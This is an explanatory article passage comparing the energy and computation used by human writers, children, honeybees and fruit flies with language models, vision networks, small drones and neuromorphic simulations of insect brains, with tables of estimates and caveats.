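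Ren and colleagues, including three researchers from the first study, used narrower boundaries for a 500-word page, which takes a person 1.67 hours to write at the same speed. They estimated that Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized language model, uses 19.5 Wh for the page, including cooling. For the writer, they counted a share of home electricity use. The table compares their results under narrower and wider boundaries.

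| What counts for the writer | Energy per page | Compared with Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's increase over rest | 1.7 Wh | 0.09 times |
| Whole brain | 33 Wh | 1.7 times |
| Whole body | 167 Wh | 8.5 times |
| Home electricity, India | 66 Wh | 3.4 times |
| Home electricity, US | 850 Wh | 44 times |
| All energy use, US | 16,800 Wh | 860 times |

If the energy of the whole brain is counted, a writer who worked twice as fast would use slightly less energy than the model. A much smaller model, Gemma-2B-it, used only 0.24 Wh per page, less than even the extra energy the brain uses for thinking. But Ren and colleagues did not compare the quality of the writing, and a model that small may produce a page too poor to use.

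One criticism of both studies is that a writer who has a chatbot write a page still eats, heats a home and drives a car during the time saved. Ren and colleagues reply that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life, and that wages cover the worker's whole life, not just the calories burned while typing. They argue that environmental accounts should work the same way.

Their argument supports using the larger figure to describe the resources that go into an hour of labour, but it doesn't show that using a chatbot saves those resources. Emissions fall only if an activity that causes them stops, such as commuting or heating an office, and Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may spend the time they save on things that cause new emissions.

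The writer's computer is easier to count as a saving. A 75-watt laptop uses 125 Wh while its owner writes the 500-word page, over six times as much as Llama-3-70B uses. If the model writes the page and the owner switches the laptop off, that saves energy even without counting the writer's body, but the laptop provides no saving if the owner keeps using it for something else. Someone also still has to write the prompt and read the result. The brain uses 0.33 Wh during a minute of writing a prompt, about as much as the model uses to answer an ordinary prompt.

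### Raising a person and training a model

At a summit in India in February 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about AI's electricity use. Altman answered that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," citing 20 years of life and food, and then the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He argued that a fair comparison would look at the energy each uses to answer a question after training, and that AI has "probably" caught up by that measure.

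The claim about answering questions is reasonable for replies that would take a person more than a minute, but wrong for those that would take a few seconds. The claim about upbringing depends on what counts as training. A body running at 100 watts for 20 years uses 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), of which the brain uses about 3.5. The total is a rough upper figure because children's bodies are smaller. Olin-Ammentorp uses 25 years at the same power, or 22 MWh, and finds that this is about enough to train a 10-billion-parameter language model.

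Larger models take much more energy to train. Tomlinson and colleagues cite 433 MWh for BLOOM and 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, equal to 25 and 74 upbringings. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If this means all the energy they use, the run took about 350,000 MWh, or 20,000 upbringings at 100 watts. But if we also count the energy for an American child's heating, transport, goods and everything else, the run equals only 200 upbringings, because 200 people living for 20 years make 4,000 person-years.

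Ostrovsky reports that at three AI companies, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. If energy use is proportional to computing, including the rest would multiply the number of upbringings by at least four.

Counting all the energy a child uses as training energy has the same problem as counting all the energy a writer uses in a lifetime. Parents don't raise children to get questions answered, and a child who learned nothing would still need food. If we count only the extra watt or so that the brain uses for mental work, some 15,000 hours at school take about 15 kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of what the whole body uses during childhood. This excludes the school building and the teachers, just as the figure for a model's final training run excludes its engineers.

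People also keep learning after their upbringing. Olin-Ammentorp points out that they can pick up a fact in seconds, consolidate it during sleep and improve a skill over months. They can also use what they learn straight away. A person's whole body uses 100 Wh during an hour's lesson. An agent can keep new information in its context instead, but has to reread it.

### How use spreads the cost of learning

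Tomlinson and colleagues spread the training energy over ChatGPT's answers by assuming that OpenAI would retrain the model every month and that ChatGPT would answer 300 million queries a month. Dividing the training energy of 1,287 MWh by 300 million gives 4.3 Wh per query, more than ten times the energy an ordinary reply uses today.

Usage has grown since then, but so have training runs. A training run that uses 350,000 MWh adds about 1 Wh to each reply if the energy is spread over a billion replies a day for a year, or 0.1 Wh at 10 billion a day.

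The 17.5 MWh used in a person's upbringing has to be spread over a single working life. Forty years with 220 eight-hour workdays each come to 70,400 hours, so the upbringing adds about 250 Wh to each hour of work, more than the 100 Wh the body uses during that hour. This adds 415 Wh to the 500-word page, while training adds about 1 Wh to a reply from a very popular model. The gap is smaller if we attribute only part of childhood to paid work, and it disappears for some kinds of work, such as writing a book, which an author writes once and millions of people can read.

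The model's main advantage here is that it can be copied. A thousand people must each be taught to program, while a company can train a model once and run a thousand copies. The comparison therefore depends as much on the number of users as on the energy used in training.

Evolution is harder to include. If each of Altman's 100 billion people lived for 30 years at 100 watts, they used about 2.6 trillion MWh in total. That is about 330 MWh for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, or 19 times the energy of a 20-year upbringing. Almost all of it went into staying alive, and no one knows how much was needed to evolve a brain that can learn to read. Starting with the first humans is also arbitrary, since nervous systems had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years by then.

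A language model also depends on that history, because it learned from text that people wrote and runs on chips they designed. If the energy budget of a person who writes an essay should include evolution, so should that of a model trained on millions of such essays.

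## Small animals and machines on the same task

Bees and machines can both sort pictures and fly home, so their energy use and computation are easier to compare than those of a spider and a chatbot. The comparisons still depend on rough estimates of what goes on in an insect's brain.

### Matching pictures

In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, Eleni Shor (2021) estimated how much computation a honeybee and an artificial neural network each use to classify images.

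The bee results in this comparison come from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2004), in which honeybees flew through a maze with three chambers. At the entrance, each bee passed a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. In the last chamber, it saw four pictures, one from each category, with sugar water behind the one that matched the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits, the bees chose the picture identical to the sample 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

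The researchers then replaced the four pictures with new ones, none identical to the sample. The bees chose the picture from the same category about 60 percent of the time, although in training they had been rewarded only for exact matches. They could also match coloured pictures to grey versions. When all four pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they were not finding the sugar by smell.

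Every landscape in the experiment had blue sky above green or brown bush. The bees could have relied on a few such features, so the result does not mean that they know what a landscape is.

Shor compared the bees with a network by Lee and colleagues (2019), which he chose because its accuracy was closest to theirs. After seeing one example from each of five new categories, the network sorts further pictures correctly 72.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. Shor estimates that the bees' 60 percent among four choices corresponds to about 55 percent among five. The network was more accurate, but the bees may have had a harder task, since two of their categories were similar flowers. Shor also calculates that the pictures in the maze looked to the bees like images of only 20 by 20 pixels, while the network's pictures were 32 by 32.

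### How much computation the bee uses

Shor applied Carlsmith's method of counting signals between cells to the bee.

| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1 billion | Published estimate for bees |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.3 | Estimate for humans |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 10 | Estimate for humans |
| **FLOP/s for all synapses** | **3 × 10⁹** | |
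| Neurons | 1 million | Published estimate for bees |
| FLOP/s to work out when each neuron fires | 10,000 | Estimate for humans |
| **FLOP/s for all neurons** | **10¹⁰** | |
| Share of the brain doing the task | One third | Guess |
| Time per choice | 5 seconds | Guess |
| **FLOP per choice** | **2 × 10¹⁰** | |

Shor guessed the five seconds because Zhang and colleagues did not time the choices. In a ten-minute test, about ten bees made two visits each, which leaves 30 seconds per visit, and Shor assumed that a bee spends only a small part of a visit choosing. The one-third figure is the mushroom bodies' share of the brain's neurons. Using this share is doubtful because much of a bee's visual processing happens before signals reach the mushroom bodies, which also handle smells. The human values may not suit bees either, since Shor notes that small animals can often see faster changes than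 large ones, so their synapses may receive more spikes.

The figure of one million neurons is rounded up from the older count of 960,000, which BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* takes from a 2001 review. Using the later count of 613,000 lowers the estimate only to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice. The estimate depends far more on the values used for the human brain. Carlsmith's lowest and highest values give 3 × 10⁸ and 10¹² FLOP per choice, even if the guesses about time and the share of the brain are right.

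Shor estimated the network's computation at 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousandth of the bee's, but this figure is probably much too low. Shor scaled down the computation of a related network to account for fewer layers and smaller pictures, and acknowledged that a direct calculation would be more accurate. The related network shrinks each picture before doing most of its computation, whereas the network by Lee and colleagues processes it at full size in the first layers. Lee and colleagues' network has four groups of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels. Adding up the arithmetic for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives about 520 million multiplications and as many additions, or 10⁹ FLOP.

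The bee then uses about 15 times as much computation as the network, instead of 1,000 times. With Carlsmith's full range, the bee could use anything from a third as much to more than 1,000 times as much, so the comparison can't establish which of the two needs more computation.

### Is the comparison fair to the bee?

The network can only classify pictures, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement, judge distance and steer. The researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in the discussion of Shor's post, and Shor considers it probably the largest bias against the bee. A bee that only had to classify pictures could presumably have evolved a much smaller brain.

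The bees may also have recognised the right picture more often than they chose it. Shah suggests that a bee might recognise it 90 percent of the time but sometimes fly elsewhere anyway. The results are consistent with this, because the bees did no better when the correct picture was identical to the sample. Shor blames their poor eyesight instead. At least one bee did much better than average, choosing the right category in 29 of 34 visits in one test.

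Bees also need fewer examples. The network learned to compare pictures from thousands of labelled images before it saw the five new categories. The bees saw one training picture per category, though they saw it many times. However, evolution had shaped the bees' vision, and they may have learned from flowers outside the maze. These advantages are hard to measure.

When Shor published, the best of the newer vision models were already getting about 90 percent right on the test where the chosen network got 72.8 percent. A commenter added that storing numbers in 8 bits and removing weights close to zero can greatly reduce the computation, with a small loss of accuracy.

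The objection that machines do only one task applies less to some newer models. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, produces a general description of a picture that other programs can use to classify objects, outline them or estimate their distance. Its smallest version has about 21 million parameters and divides a standard picture into 256 patches. At two FLOP per parameter for each patch, it uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture, close to the central estimate for the bee. A machine with more of the bee's visual abilities may need about as much computation as the bee, although DINOv2 does not navigate.

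Shor wanted to test an assumption behind Ajeya Cotra's forecast, that a machine able to transform the economy would need roughly as much computation as a human brain. Using the factor of 1,000 moved the forecast's median date from about 2050 to 2035, though Shor advised moving it only to 2045. Shah guessed that such a machine would need a twentieth of the brain's computation instead of a thousandth. The corrected figure for the network gives a similar ratio for a different reason, but one task with such a wide margin of error is weak evidence about human brains.

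### From operations to joules

At the human average of 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, a bee's brain with 613,000 neurons would use 0.14 milliwatts, or 0.7 millijoules in five seconds. A third of that is 0.23 millijoules. Average power per neuron differs across other animals and brain regions, so the whole brain could use anywhere from 0.1 to 2 millijoules in those five seconds.

The network's 10⁹ FLOP use 0.5 millijoules at the H100's energy per operation. Fetching the network's 12.4 million parameters from main memory adds 2.3 millijoules, unless the chip keeps them in nearby memory or uses them for many pictures at once.

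Counting the whole device requires two more assumptions, that a flying honeybee uses 50 milliwatts and that a small computer drawing 5 watts takes a hundredth of a second to classify a picture. Five watts is the low-power setting of the Jetson Nano, which *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023) compared with a more specialised chip.

| What counts | Bee | Machine |
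|---|---|---|
| Third of the brain, or arithmetic alone | 0.23 mJ | 0.5 mJ |
| Whole brain, or arithmetic and fetching | 0.7 mJ | 2.8 mJ |
| Whole device, while it makes the choice | 250 mJ | 50 mJ |
| Whole device, on for five seconds | 250 mJ | 25,000 mJ |

The bee uses less energy than the machine in the first two rows, more in the third, and a hundredth as much in the last. The machine does best when it has a steady supply of pictures and finishes each one quickly. A bee in a maze sees only a few pictures, and a computer that has to stay on between them wastes nearly all its energy waiting.

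### Flying

Flying takes far more energy than computing, both for bees and for most small drones. The Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone that many laboratories use, has a battery that holds about 0.9 watt-hours and lasts about seven minutes in flight. The drone therefore uses roughly 8 watts, nearly all of it for the motors.

Navigation can use much less power. *TinySense* (2025), a paper about lighter electronics for insect-sized robots, cites a 2019 neural network system that steers tiny drones by sight using 64 milliwatts. That would be 0.8 percent of the Crazyflie's power. The bee's brain uses power equal to about 0.3 percent of the 50 milliwatts assumed for its flight. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) cites a chip that uses only 2 milliwatts to work out how a drone is moving from its camera and motion sensors.

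Because the chip uses so little of the drone's power, a more efficient one would hardly lengthen the flight. Cutting the chip's 64 milliwatts to zero would add about three seconds to a seven-minute flight. A lighter chip or battery helps more, because the motors have less weight to lift.

Weight is the main obstacle for robots as small as insects. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) describes a robot that performs aerobatics using a network with only 128 artificial neurons in its intermediate layers. The network calculates new commands 1,000 times a second, or three times per wingbeat. Slowing the updates to 200 a second made only a moderate difference, but at 50 the robot flew much worse. The control therefore takes little computation. But the robot did not carry its power source or the computer that ran the network, and it relied on cameras around the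 flight area to track its position.

*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) reports a robot that carries its own sensors and computer and weighs 1.29 grams, about 13 times as much as a honeybee. It still needs an outside power supply to fly. Most robots of this kind depend on outside equipment that limits their flight to a space smaller than half a metre on each side.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nervous systems, can reduce the power needed for vision. Their artificial neurons send spikes and do most of their computing only when a spike arrives. The chips are often paired with event cameras, which record only the parts of a scene where brightness changes. Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, combined the two to steer a small drone through complex surroundings. The drone navigated about as well as with an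 ordinary network and used markedly less power for navigation.

Power figures for such chips often cover only part of the system. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* describes a drone that carried Intel's Loihi chip on a board that could not measure energy. The researchers instead measured the network's energy use on a larger board in the laboratory, leaving out the energy needed to prepare the camera's data and move it on and off the chip. This is a reasonable way to compare two chips, but it does not give the total energy the drone uses for vision.

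Bee-Nav, a drone navigation system from Delft University of Technology, comes closer to doing a bee's own task. A honeybee leaving the hive makes a short flight to learn the landmarks nearby. According to Scientific American, it tracks its direction and speed on longer trips, then uses the landmarks on the way back to correct accumulated errors. Similarly, Bee-Nav uses a short learning flight to train a tiny neural network to work out the direction and distance home from a panoramic image. The drone can then fly off, return by adding up its own movements, and use the network to find its exact starting point.

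In tests, the drone came back to within half a metre of its starting point on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. On flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy weather, it succeeded 70 percent of the time. MAVLab's *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate* suggests using such drones to monitor crops in greenhouses.

A bee can forage several kilometres from its hive. It finds flowers, learns which ones are worth visiting, lands on them in the wind, gathers food, avoids predators and refuels itself. Bee-Nav shows that returning home takes only a small network, but the drone can do almost none of these other tasks. Nobody has built a bee-sized machine that can do all of this, so we cannot fairly compare any machine's energy use with the whole bee's.

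### Running a fly's wiring on a chip

Another approach is to copy a whole brain's connections into a machine. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) did this for the female fruit fly, using 12 of Intel's newer neuromorphic chips. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections. The connectome has 50 million synapses, but the model combines all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single, stronger connection.

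Each model neuron has two variables, a voltage and an input current. Arriving spikes raise or lower the current, which pushes the voltage up or down. Both then fade, the current over about 5 milliseconds and the voltage over about 20. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Every neuron follows the same equations, and every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive.

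To test the model, the researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and checked which others fired. Only about 0.3 percent of the brain's neurons became active, since the model has no background activity. The chips' results closely matched those of an ordinary simulation, with small differences that the researchers traced to their simplifications. The researchers then made all the neurons fire at chosen rates to see how the simulation speed changed.

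Wang and colleagues do not report how much power the chips used, but a measurement on a much smaller nervous system allows a rough estimate. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) simulated the roundworm's 302 neurons on one such chip. Simulating 0.3 seconds of activity took 0.0258 seconds and used 0.0131 joules, an average power of about 0.51 watts. At the same power per chip, 12 chips would draw about 6.1 watts.

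| Activity in the simulated fly | Time on Loihi 2 | Time on an ordinary computer | Estimated energy on Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar test | 0.054 s | 4.4 s | 0.33 J |
| 1 spike per neuron per second | 0.28 s | 10.1 s | 1.7 J |
| 5 spikes per neuron per second | 0.95 s | 10.7 s | 5.8 J |
| 40 spikes per neuron per second | 5.8 s | 14.0 s | 35 J |

Each row covers one second of simulated time, so the chips run faster than a real fly when the simulated neurons average about five spikes a second or fewer. With time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, the sugar test took 0.012 seconds.

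If a fly's neurons used as much power as the average human neuron, a living fly brain of this size would use about 32 microwatts. The 12 chips draw about 190,000 times as much. Because they run the sugar test 19 times faster than real time, they use about 10,000 times as much energy per simulated second as the living brain would use in one second. At one spike per neuron per second, which may be more realistic, they use about 50,000 times as much.

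These ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured the power of a fly's brain directly, and estimates based on other per-neuron averages range from 6 to 98 microwatts. The estimate for the chips is probably low, since the worm simulation left most of its chip unused. Simulating two of the worm's neurons took 93 percent as much energy as simulating all 302, so nearly all the energy went to keeping the chip on.

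Energy use also depends heavily on the machine. Rosen and colleagues ran almost the same worm model on a small computer with a graphics processor, which used 28.5 joules more than it would have used while idle. That is about 2,200 times the total energy Loihi 2 used.

*FPGAFly* (Ye, October 2026) put a larger fly connectome on a single low-cost chip. The chip is an FPGA, whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. The model covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. Across 2,000 tests with images of handwritten digits, simulating 100 milliseconds took 87 milliseconds on average and never more than 93. The simulation fell behind real time when very bright images made many neurons fire, averaging 108 milliseconds for a constant white image.

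Ye gives no power figure either. The living fly's nervous system would use about 38 microwatts at the human average per neuron, so for every watt the FPGA board draws, the simulation uses about 23,000 times as much energy as the fly's nervous system.

Both simulations leave out much of what shapes a fly's behavior. Their connections never change, so a simulated fly can't learn to avoid the smell of banana. They have no dopamine or other slow chemical signals, and their types of neuron differ only in their connections. They also have no body, so nothing they do changes what they sense next. Adding these features would require still more computation, while the living fly's 30 or 40 microwatts already include the energy for them.

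### Why copying a brain takes more energy than doing its task

A living neuron's voltage changes as charge builds up on its membrane and leaks away. A simulation has to calculate that voltage repeatedly. Ye's chip updates each of 166,700 simulated neurons 10,000 times a second, which makes about 1.7 billion updates a second. Each update takes three multiplications, so the chip performs about 5 billion multiplications a second even when no neuron fires.

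A simulation also includes every neuron, whether or not the task needs it. When Ye used the simulated fly to recognise handwritten digits, a simple program read the answers from 554 of its neurons and got 86.9 percent right. Showing each digit for 100 milliseconds takes about 500 million multiplications for the neuron updates alone. A classifier that works directly from the picture's 256 pixels, with one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, takes 2,560 multiplications and typically gets around 90 percent right. The simulation therefore used about 200,000 times as much arithmetic without being more accurate, but the result is little evidence of what a fly can do, because the fly's wiring did not evolve to read digits.

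Much of the detail in the copy also made no difference to the answers. To fit the model on the chip, Ye stored each neuron's state in fewer bits. Only 42 percent of the spikes still occurred at exactly the same times, but overall activity stayed nearly the same and the answers for all 10,000 digits were unchanged.

*Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* describes a single-task model with one spiking neuron that did about as well at counting as free-flying honeybees. Like Vasas and Chittka's four-neuron counter, the model leaves out the many other neurons a real bee would need to find the items and fly past them.
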